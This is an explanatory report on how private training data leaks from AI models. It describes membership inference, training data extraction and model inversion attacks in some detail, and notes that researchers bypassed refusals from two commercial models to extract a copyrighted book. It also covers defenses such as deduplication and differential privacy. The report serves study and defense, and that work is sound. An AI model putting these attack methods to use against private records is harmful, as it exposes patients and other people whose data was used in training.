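# Protecting private training data in AI models from unintended exposure

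## What OpenAI asked for, and how training data gets out of a model

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The developer can delete the examples after training, but the parameters can still contain traces of individual ones, and someone who has only the finished model can sometimes extract those traces. If the examples were private records, the people in them lose some privacy even though nobody broke into a database.

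Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, so that doctors can forecast what is likely to happen next from a patient's history, and then lets outsiders use the model over the internet. An outsider who has never seen the records and can't get into the hospital's systems may still be able to learn something about the patients. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this with discharge records from Texas hospitals. They trained models on the records and could tell from the models' outputs alone whether a particular record had been in the training data, with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

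Concern about private data leaking predates today's AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace it to Dinur and Nissim, who showed how to recover individuals' data from summary statistics. The US Census Bureau later studied the same risk in its own data, which motivated it to use differential privacy in the 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result.

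### OpenAI's grant program

OpenAI has funded some research on protecting private training data through its Cybersecurity Grant Program. The program launched in 2023 with a fund of $1 million and grants in increments of $10,000. OpenAI suggested sixteen project ideas at launch, none of which concerned what a model reveals about its training data. The closest was improving confidential computing on GPUs, which keeps data hidden while the chip processes it.

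By June 2024 OpenAI had received over 600 applications for its cybersecurity grants. *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024), OpenAI's progress report on the work it had sponsored, briefly describes a grant to Adam Breuer's lab at Dartmouth College. According to the report, attackers can reconstruct private training data by interacting with a neural network, and defending against them usually reduces accuracy and lengthens training. The lab was pursuing the difficult goal of preventing these attacks "without compromising accuracy or efficiency". OpenAI gave no measurements and did not state the size of the grant.

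The following March, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) gave the subject its own label, "model privacy," and listed it as one of five priority areas for new applications, alongside software patching, detection and response, the integration of AI with security tools, and the security of AI agents. The whole entry reads: "Enhancing robustness against unintended exposure of private training data." OpenAI named no method and set no target, so an applicant could have proposed almost anything from a new attack benchmark to a new training algorithm. By then, the company had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3%. It also introduced microgrants, paid as credits for using OpenAI's models through its API. These credits are more useful for probing those models from outside than for testing a defense that has to be added during training.

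It is hard to tell whether the priority still stands. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* called for ideas that touch on "the priorities we've outlined" but did not list them. Applicants could request a full grant or credits, and OpenAI ruled out offensive projects. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in credits through the program and sought teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Two months later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), it named the initial recipients as Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, which all work on software supply chains or vulnerability research. OpenAI did not mention model privacy in either announcement. It did not withdraw the priority either, but a researcher proposing a privacy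 defense would have had little reason to think the $10 million was for them.

OpenAI's term "model privacy" can be misleading. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues use "model privacy attacks" for attempts to steal a model's parameters or design, and "data privacy attacks" for attempts to learn about its training data. OpenAI's "model privacy" falls under their "data privacy".

### What a model memorizes

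Memorization means that a model's parameters encode information about a specific training example. It is easy to confuse with ordinary learning, because both let a model say something true about a patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two 36-year-old patients. The first has weight loss and a cough, and the model suggests tuberculosis based on general medical knowledge. The second has high blood pressure and knee pain, but the model still suggests tuberculosis because this patient's diagnosis was in the training data, and so it reveals part of the patient's record.

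Shokri and colleagues make the same distinction. If a model learns that some visible trait goes with a genetic disease, anyone can infer the disease from the trait, even in people whose records the hospital never held. No developer of a useful model can prevent this, since the correlation is a fact about the population. So they ask only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everybody else.

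Feldman, in theoretical work that Vassilev and colleagues summarize, showed that a model has to memorize some training labels to reach nearly the best possible accuracy on new cases, so developers probably can't prevent all memorization without making models less accurate. For example, if only one patient in the data has a certain combination of symptoms, the model may have to remember that patient to be right about the next one who has it. A model is therefore most likely to memorize patients with unusual records, who are also the easiest to identify.

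### Two kinds of access

How much training data an attacker can recover depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as when a hospital puts its model behind a web page. With white-box access, they also have the model's parameters, as anyone would if the hospital posted the model file for download.

Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" in two senses. At one point they define a white-box attacker as someone who knows everything about the system, including its training data, which would leave a privacy attacker nothing to learn. For privacy attacks, they use a narrower sense, in which the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. Black-box access may give the attacker a probability for every possible answer or only the top answer, and researchers have built attacks that work with the top answer alone.

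### Three attacks on one hospital

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups training data extraction, membership inference and model inversion under the heading "model to data". The attacks differ in what the attacker must know beforehand and what the attacker learns.

**Training data extraction** means prompting a generative model until it outputs text or images it memorized from training. The hospital's forecasting model is generative because it takes the start of a patient's history, as a series of medical codes, and produces a continuation. The attacker needs only black-box access and some facts about the target to use as a prompt. If the attack works, the model outputs the rest of that patient's record, and the patient is harmed. Tonekaboni and colleagues define success strictly, counting the model as having memorized data only if a prompt *p*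 followed by the model's most likely continuation *s* is part of a training record.

They then tried a looser and more practical test on EHRMamba2, a model trained on a public collection of hospital records called MIMIC-IV. They gave the model part of a patient's record, with every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and sampled many continuations. They counted the diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. Given only a patient's age, the model made no such predictions. Given the first 50 codes of the record, it predicted a mental health diagnosis in 202 cases and was right in about 72% of them, but those correct predictions covered only about 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis.

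Often, probably little of this is memory. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a competent doctor might. In another, the prompt described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a brief emergency visit, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that prediction as suspicious, although a doctor might reply that repeated falls at 48 are themselves a hint. They check such cases by changing a personal detail, such as the age, and running the prompt again. If the diagnosis disappears after a small change, the model was probably recalling one person. In the two cases they illustrate, a hepatitis C and an alcohol abuse prediction, the answer changed little for people of similar age, which suggests that the model was drawing on general patterns.

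In **membership inference**, the attacker already has a record and wants to determine whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trained its model only on patients of its HIV clinic, confirming that a neighbor's record was in the data confirms the neighbor's diagnosis. Even for a general model, membership can reveal where someone was treated.

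The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they trained on. The simplest version, from Yeom and colleagues, uses the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its prediction is on a record. The attacker picks a threshold, typically the average loss on training examples, and declares a member whenever

loss(record) < threshold.

Shokri and colleagues used a more elaborate method. The attacker trains several "shadow models" to imitate the hospital's model, using their own similar data. Since the attacker chose that data, they know which records each shadow model trained on. They use the shadow models' outputs to train a classifier that distinguishes records a model trained on from records it didn't. Then they send the neighbor's record to the hospital's model and feed the output to the classifier, which predicts whether the record was in the training data. The attacker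 doesn't need the hospital model's parameters, or even to know what kind of model it is. When Google's and Amazon's commercial services built models from 10,000 retail shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's and 74% against Amazon's.

Those figures do not apply to every hospital. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a different membership test on 10,000 samples from EHRMamba2, and the scores of members and non-members overlapped so heavily that the difference was not statistically significant. One likely factor is overfitting, where a model fits its training data much better than new data. Small datasets make it more likely, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) identifies small groups of hospital patients as a common cause of high memorization. Shokri and colleagues caution that overfitting is not the only cause of leakage,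 so a model that generalizes well can still leak.

**Model inversion** uses a trained model to build a likeness of its training data. For this the hospital needs a different model, say one at the check-in desk that recognizes patients by their faces. The attacker begins with a random image, asks how confident the model is that it shows a certain patient, changes the image slightly, and keeps the changes that raise the confidence. With white-box access they can calculate which change helps most. With black-box access they have to search by trial and error, which takes many more queries. (Shokri and colleagues used a similar search to invent training records for their shadow models.)

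The result resembles what the model associates with that label, but Vassilev and colleagues stress that it is not an actual training image. How much harm it does depends on the label. If the label is one person, the result is a likeness of that person's face, but if it is "pneumonia", the result is a blend of many patients' X-rays and may expose nobody. Some reconstruction attacks do recover actual training examples. Haim and colleagues did so from the parameters of a neural network that sorts inputs into two classes, which requires white-box access.

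The attacks can also be combined. A common way to extract training text is to have the model generate a lot of text, then use membership inference to pick out the passages that came from the training data.

### Leaks of other kinds

A hospital's AI system can expose private information in other ways, which call for other remedies. When a doctor types a patient's details into an assistant, staff at the company running it can read them. OpenAI also funded a prototype by the company Mithril Security that runs models inside protected hardware, so that even the provider's administrators cannot see what users send. If the assistant looks up documents in the hospital's files to answer questions, someone may get it to reproduce them. The leaked text then comes from documents the model was given to answer a question, not from its training data.

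Stealing a model's parameters is a separate problem from extracting its training data, but the two are related because a successful thief goes from black-box to white-box access. The finished model also needs protection even if the data was encrypted during training. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods can keep the records hidden throughout training and still produce a model that leaks them to anyone who queries it.

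### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how large the leak is. A failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites work from 2022 showing that the standard shadow-model test substantially understates what models reveal. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that counting leaked data can instead overstate the harm. In their tests, the continuations that best matched real patients were mostly routine lab measurements, usually with normal values. Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how much the attacker is assumed to know already, and on whether one looks at the average patient or one with a rare diagnosis.

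The other dispute is over protection. Applying differential privacy to training limits what any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about a single record, but it usually reduces accuracy and adds computing time. The Dartmouth grant was a bet that less demanding defenses, supported by experiments against known attacks, can protect data well enough. Research on doctored inputs, which trick a model into misreading an image, offers a discouraging precedent. Vassilev and colleagues recount that many published defenses in that field held up against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. Supporters of the less demanding methods can answer that a hospital unwilling to accept less accurate diagnoses may otherwise train its model with no protection.

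## How much private data language models give up

Researchers disagree about how much training data language models leak. Some think leakage from deployed models remains a serious risk, because experimenters keep extracting long passages of training data from them. Others point out that a typical record is one among many millions, and that even a well-equipped attacker can barely tell whether it was in the training data. Both views rest on careful experiments, and much of the disagreement comes from applying results about one kind of text or attack to another.

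### Whole books from deployed models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover eleven in-copyright books from four commercial models, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass initial refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

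The researchers recovered 10% of a book or less in most of their experiments, even though they mostly picked books that an earlier study found to be heavily memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They used different settings for each model, so the four percentages can't be used to rank the models by safety. The models date from the first half of 2025. When the researchers checked again that December, their method still worked on some of the systems.

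A commercial model can hold nearly all of a book in its parameters, but that is weak evidence that someone could extract a private record from it. A famous novel appears across the internet in full copies and thousands of quotations, while a patient's discharge letter probably appears in the training data once. The literature review in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, reports that Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. Anyone can also look up the opening lines of *Harry Potter* to use as a prompt and check the output against the book, but someone trying to extract a stranger's letter usually has neither its opening nor the original.

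Language models memorize some text that appears only once in their training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, on 1,000 such passages. They supplied the first 50 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of each passage, and about half the time their top-ranked continuation matched the next 50 exactly. But the passages came from a benchmark whose designers chose text that was comparatively easy to extract, so the rate for ordinary text is far lower.

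### Email addresses, phone numbers and bookings

Researchers mostly test whether models reproduce personal details on older open models, because they need the training text to check the results and most companies don't publish theirs. They often use Pythia, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses. They checked 483 personal details by hand, gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail, and took the model's most likely continuation. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest they tested, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model got almost 20% of the email addresses right but only about 4% of the phone numbers.

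*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) added a check that each leak came from a particular document. It sampled 32 continuations for each of 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced its exact address or number when prompted with the text that preceded it, and did not produce it when prompted with unrelated text. By that standard, Pythia-6.9B leaked 83 documents, or 16.6%. The rate was about 36% for code and configuration files and 12% for prose. Programmers presumably published some of the addresses in code on purpose, so the prose rate is probably the better guide to private correspondence.

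In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on text from crawled web pages, using longer prompts of 200 tokens. The leakiest model, GPT-J 6B, produced 1,020 of 9,005 Twitter handles, 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. As a share of the prompts, phone numbers came out most often (16.5%) and handles least (11.3%). Nazare and colleagues conclude that handles leak most, which is true only of the raw counts.

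When they also translated the prompts into Italian, the multilingual model Llama 3.2 3B still produced 91% as many handles as it had in English. Paraphrasing the English prompts had a much larger effect, cutting the number of handles and email addresses recovered to between a quarter and a third of the original. An attacker therefore needs something close to the original wording, but a person who has the text right before a phone number will often have the number too. This narrows the realistic cases to ones where the attacker has the surrounding text without the private data, such as a document with the contact details blacked out.

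An attacker who doesn't care whose data they get needs less information to start with. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J 6B 5,000 times with a blank email header and got, on average, 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence that was part of the model's training data. They counted only addresses found in those emails, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address.

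These models all learned from general web text. A company is more likely to put customer data into a model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 dialogues about restaurant bookings, train journeys and similar errands. Such a bot condenses each conversation into a short record containing, for example, a restaurant, time, party size and phone number. The researchers tried to make the bot output these records without giving it the conversations.

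The researchers generated many candidate records, ranked them by how strongly the bot favored them, and checked the top 100. When the attacker knew nothing about any customer beforehand, at best 42% of those records and 76% of the individual values in them matched the training data. If the attacker already knew part of a booking, the best results rose to over 70% of records and 100% of values.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound because they measure how many of the attacker's best guesses were correct, not the share of customers exposed. A guess counted as correct if it matched any part of a real record, so "train, Friday, two people" would pass even though it could describe hundreds of travelers. The attack also needs the bot's probabilities, which some services hide. Still, it is easy to imagine an attacker who knows that someone booked a certain hotel and wants the rest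 of the itinerary.

Repetition also mattered here. Knowing more of a booking at first made Zhang and colleagues' guesses about the rest less accurate, although they had expected it to make extraction easier. The bot had trained on each conversation turn by turn, so a detail mentioned early reappeared in the record for every later turn. Details mentioned late appeared fewer times and were harder to extract.

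### Memory or a good guess

A model can guess an email address correctly without having memorized it. If the prompt mentions Jane Smith of Acme, jane.smith@acme.com is a reasonable guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a correct output is evidence of memorization only if the model does better on training text than on similar text it wasn't trained on.

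An earlier method searched for short prompts that made a model output a given sentence, and counted success as a sign of memorization. It worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing all the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues used the method to make Llama 2 13B output that line too, but they also got the model to output something it could not have memorized, which the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

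Their test starts with a set of comparison texts that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the candidate in source, format and length. For the candidate and every comparison text, the researcher computes the same score, such as the probability that the model completes the text correctly from its opening. The researcher also chooses an acceptable error rate α, the chance of wrongly declaring an unseen text memorized. With N comparison texts ranked from the highest score down, the threshold is the score in position

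K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The candidate counts as memorized only if it beats that score.

With 999 comparison texts and an error rate of 1%, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the candidate has to beat the tenth-highest score. If the model had never seen the candidate either, the candidate would be a text of the same kind as the others and equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it would land in the top ten 1% of the time. With fewer than 99 comparison texts, K rounds down to zero, and no score is high enough to show that the model has seen the candidate at that error rate.

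The guarantee depends on how closely the texts match. It also applies to one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 1,000 unseen texts should expect about ten false alarms. A text that fails the test may still be memorized, since a different prompt might have led the model to reproduce it.

Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. They took 5,000 passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended, and asked the model to complete each one from a 50-token opening. When the ending was ten tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training endings and about 1.84% of the unseen ones. Because the model could get some endings right without having memorized them, a study that looked only at training text would have overstated memorization by roughly a third. With 50-token endings, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly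 all the training endings it reproduced were memorized.

Guessing is a problem for the studies of personal details because email addresses and phone numbers are short. Subramani and colleagues did not compare their 13.6% with a baseline from unseen text. Maricato's check removes addresses that the model produces in any context, but it would miss one that the model guessed from a name in the real preceding text. I expect phone numbers to be harder to guess, and 19 of the 200 documents with phone numbers leaked. Guessing probably inflates the published rates, but it's unlikely to fully explain them.

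The same approach can also reveal memorization that an attacker could hardly use. Using a newer book by the same author for comparison, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The model was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Extracting some of the rest would be expected to take longer than the age of the universe. The smaller figure is more relevant to someone worried about strangers reading their data, though a court deciding whether the model contains a copy of the book might care about the larger one.

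### The typical record

Membership inference is a more modest goal than extraction, since the attacker already has the text and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Researchers usually report its success as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

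Several early studies of language models reported AUCs around 0.8, but many had used old web pages as the training texts and newer pages as the texts outside the training set, so an attack could score well just by telling old pages from new ones. On one such benchmark, Maricato reached 0.97 with a classifier that used only the words in each text, not the language model. On a fairer benchmark, sampling from the model added no significant information beyond the words themselves.

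Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this flaw and used a much stronger attack. It relies on reference models, which resemble the shadow models of Shokri and colleagues. The attacker takes a large pool of text and trains many models, each on a random half of it, so that about half the models have seen any given text. They measure each model's loss on that text, which gives one set of losses from models that saw it and another from models that didn't. Finally they measure the target model's loss on the same text and ask which set it fits better:

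score = P(loss | text was in the training data) / P(loss | text was not).

A score above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data. The attack improves on a single loss threshold by accounting for how predictable each text is. A cliché has a low loss in every model, so a low loss on it is little evidence of membership.

Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack. When the target model was trained for a single pass over its data, as is common for large language models, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is better than guessing but not by much. Few real attackers could train that many reference models, and attacks using less compute on the same models would presumably do worse.

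The result is reassuring for a typical web page, but it doesn't extend to every model. Repeating the training data raised the risk. Training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.797 after ten passes. Developers often make several passes when they fine-tune on a small dataset, so a customer service bot may be more exposed than the model it was built on. The tested models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and when Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, larger models were easier to attack.

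The researchers also checked whether the texts most exposed to membership inference were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data, but none of these was extractable in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between the two attacks, so a developer can't treat low risk from one as evidence of low risk from the other.

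### People whom the averages hide

An AUC averages over everyone in the dataset, so it can hide a small group at very high risk. Suppose an attack identifies one training record in a thousand with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC would be 0.5005, which looks harmless, but the attack would expose 100 people in a dataset of 100,000 patients.

Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in medical AI, in a study that *Nature* published in June 2026. They attacked models trained on seven clinical datasets, including medical images, electrocardiograms and health records (Nature Asia, *Health sciences*, 2026). One dataset held 377,110 chest X-rays (Physics World, *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*). For each record, they compared the model's confidence with that of a model trained without the record. The attacks failed for much of the data but identified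 some patients with nearly 100% certainty (TUM, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models*, 2026). The trade publication DHInsights reports that the share of patients vulnerable to near-perfect attacks ranged from 1 in 10,000 at the low end to 1 in 10 in the largest models.

Groups with few patients in the data, such as racial minorities and people with rare diseases, were over-represented among the 1% of patients most exposed. This fits Feldman's argument that a model may have to memorize unusual cases to get similar ones right.

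As with the HIV clinic, membership in the training data can reveal a diagnosis that the record doesn't show. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, gives the example of a model trained on routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work.

These models were not general-purpose chatbots, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, but averages can hide individual risk there too. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant difference between members and non-members in their hospital model, but they compared whole groups and could have missed a few exposed patients. Knolle and colleagues want developers to assess each patient's risk before release and to use differential privacy, which limits how well membership inference can work against any single record.

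### Removing duplicates and refusing requests

Repetition makes memorization worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model research, describes removing duplicate text before training as standard practice and recounts a 2022 experiment in which retraining on deduplicated text substantially reduced privacy risks. According to a summary in *Merlin*, Lee and colleagues found that removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold.

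Maricato, however, found no measurable reduction in leaked email addresses and phone numbers when a model had trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. A test on 500 documents could miss a modest reduction but would probably detect a tenfold one. One likely explanation is that an address can appear in the signatures of hundreds of messages that are not duplicates of one another. Searching for exact repeats also misses near-copies, which Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies do. Removing duplicates takes few resources and is clearly worth doing, but it does little to protect a person whose details the model memorized from a single document.

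Refusals can limit how much memorized text a model outputs. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, which is why Ahmed and colleagues recovered only 4.0% of the book. That figure is a poor measure of how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused at first, but the researchers still recovered 95.8% of the book from it.

Refusals are probably less useful for private records than for novels. A company can train a model to recognize requests for a bestseller, but it's much harder to teach the model which of millions of obscure sentences came from somebody's medical file. Refusals also leave the parameters unchanged, so they offer little protection against an attacker with white-box access. And they don't address membership inference, where the attacker supplies the text and needs only the model's probabilities for it.

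## Differential privacy as a guarantee, and what it costs

Removing duplicates and training a model to refuse requests both reduce leaks that researchers already know how to measure, but a developer using these defenses still can't tell how much a better attack would recover. Supporters of differential privacy see this as the main weakness of every defense without a guarantee, because testing against known attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can get, when the developer needs an upper bound.

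Attacks on training data do get better. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, built a network that takes in the parameters of an image classifier and outputs one of its training images. On handwritten digits, it failed unless the attacker knew the random values the classifier's parameters started from. Five million shadow models didn't help, and the researchers suspected that reconstruction might be impossible without those values. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, reconstructed training images without them. They attacked a different kind of classifier, trained on at most 40 images, but a developer who had relied on keeping the starting values secret to protect such a classifier would have been wrong.

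A differential privacy guarantee holds against any attack, even if the attacker has the model's parameters, unlimited computing power and every training record except the one being protected.

### The definition

In the form that Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

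for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs.

D could be the hospital's records and D′ the same records without Jane Smith's. The procedure has to be random, so M(D) is a different model each time the hospital runs it, and P is a probability over those runs. S could be all the models that would reveal Jane's diagnosis when prompted with her name. The inequality has to hold for every S, so the guarantee covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Any attack on Jane succeeds on some set of models, and including her record can't make the hospital much more than e^ε times as likely to produce one of them.

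Small changes in ε matter a lot because it is an exponent. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 2,981 when ε is 8. The other number, δ, is an extra allowance that has to be tiny. A hospital that published one randomly chosen record out of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it would expose somebody every time. Hayes and colleagues say that meaningful protection against membership inference needs ε of about 1 and δ no larger than 1/n.

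The hospital's model can still learn that weight loss and a cough suggest tuberculosis, since it would have learned that without Jane.

### How DP-SGD works

Developers ordinarily train a neural network through many small corrections. Each correction follows the gradient, a list of numbers (one per parameter) that describes how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, modifies this routine:

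1. Sample a batch, including each training record independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient shorter than C stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Update the parameters using the noisy total.
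6. Add up the privacy spent so far. After T updates, ε grows roughly in proportion to q√(T log(1/δ)) / σ, though developers use software that calculates a tighter figure.

Suppose most patients' records produce gradients of about length C, while the record of a patient with a very rare disease produces one 20 times as long. Clipping limits that patient's influence to the same maximum as everyone else's, and the noise then makes it hard to tell whether their record was in the batch.

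The calculation assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update. Most real attackers see only the final model, so they may learn less than ε allows.

### What ε means for membership inference

To apply the definition to membership inference, let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. So

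true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

Suppose the attacker wants to be fairly sure and accepts a false positive rate of only 0.1%. With ε = 2, the true positive rate is at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%. This limit applies to every patient, so it rules out the near-certain identifications that Knolle and colleagues found.

With ε = 8, the same calculation gives 298%, which sets no limit. Swapping D and D′ gives another bound, but it only limits the attacker to detecting 99.97% of members. Even ε = 2 allows a true positive rate of up to 74% if the attacker accepts wrongly flagging one non-member in ten.

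Many developers nevertheless treat ε = 8 as acceptable. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) use a common scale from Ponomareva and colleagues on which ε up to 1 is strong, 1 to 10 is reasonable, and anything higher is weak. They point out that only the strong tier rests on the guarantee, while the other two rest on common practice and experiments with attacks. A hospital that trains at ε = 8 and worries about membership inference therefore relies on much the same kind of evidence as one that uses a defense without a guarantee.

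### Why reconstruction is easier to prevent

Membership is a yes-or-no question, so an attacker can often guess the answer. Reconstructing a photograph takes far more information, and a model can leak a little about a record without leaking enough to rebuild it. Balle and colleagues make this precise. When δ is zero,

probability of reconstruction ≤ κ · e^ε,

where κ is the success rate of the best guess by someone who has never seen the model.

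If the secret is a random nine-digit number, κ is one in a billion. With ε = 8, the attacker's chance of reconstructing it is at most about 3 in a million, even though the same ε gives almost no protection against membership inference. But if the attacker has already narrowed the number to 1,000 candidates, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer gives any protection.

Experiments show that differential privacy can stop reconstruction even at a large ε. Balle and colleagues found that DP-SGD defeated their attack on handwritten digits with a negligible loss of accuracy. At strict settings, the attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the ones it was trying to recover. Hayes and colleagues later used a much stronger attack, which drew on every update from training. It began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for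 small color photographs.

These thresholds are poor guides for other data, partly because the attacker in that experiment had no shortlist of likely images. Hayes and colleagues also found that DP-SGD settings with the same ε could allow quite different rates of reconstruction, so ε alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction. Bourne and Allison calculate a minimum reconstruction error directly from the training settings and a sample of similar data. Their bounds remain informative at some values of ε above 10, but they apply to the average error across the population, so they offer less assurance to a patient with an unusual scan.

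Whether a developer can accept a large ε depends on what must stay secret. Membership of a social network is usually public but the photos people share privately are not, so an ε that only prevents reconstruction of the photos may be enough. An HIV clinic needs a smaller ε because it must also hide who its patients are.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one record, and the developer decides what a record is. If the hospital counts each visit separately, a patient with four visits gets much less protection than a patient with one. With ε = 2 per visit and a 0.1% false positive rate, applying the inequality once for each visit caps the chance of detection at 0.74% for one visit, 5.5% for two and 40% for three. For four visits there is no useful cap.

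The hospital could instead treat everything about a patient as one record, but then it has to clip each patient's combined influence, which usually reduces accuracy more. With text, it's harder to tell which records belong to whom, and a guarantee for each message does little to protect an email address that appears in many people's messages.

### VaultGemma

The most ambitious attempt to train a language model this way is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training the one-billion-parameter model with DP-SGD from the start, on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2. They warn that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, as many developers do, creates a false sense of security because the original model may already have memorized private data.

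The developers report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can contain several short documents or part of a long one, and repeated sequences count as separate records. Some documents were sampled up to seven times, though those from most sources were sampled fewer than three times. The guarantee is therefore strong for a private letter that appears once, and much weaker for a phone number that appears on many web pages.

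Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The batches had to be this large because of the noise. At VaultGemma's settings, the noise in each parameter is about 0.61 times the clipping limit, so across a billion parameters its total length is roughly 19,000 times the limit. The combined gradient of 100 sequences is at most 100 times the limit, far smaller than the noise. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement adds that the noise makes training less stable and significantly increases the computation required.

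To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they counted outputs that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized a detectable amount. This is good evidence that the training worked, but a test of 50-token passages could miss a short detail such as a phone number. A weaker model would also reproduce less text even without differential privacy.

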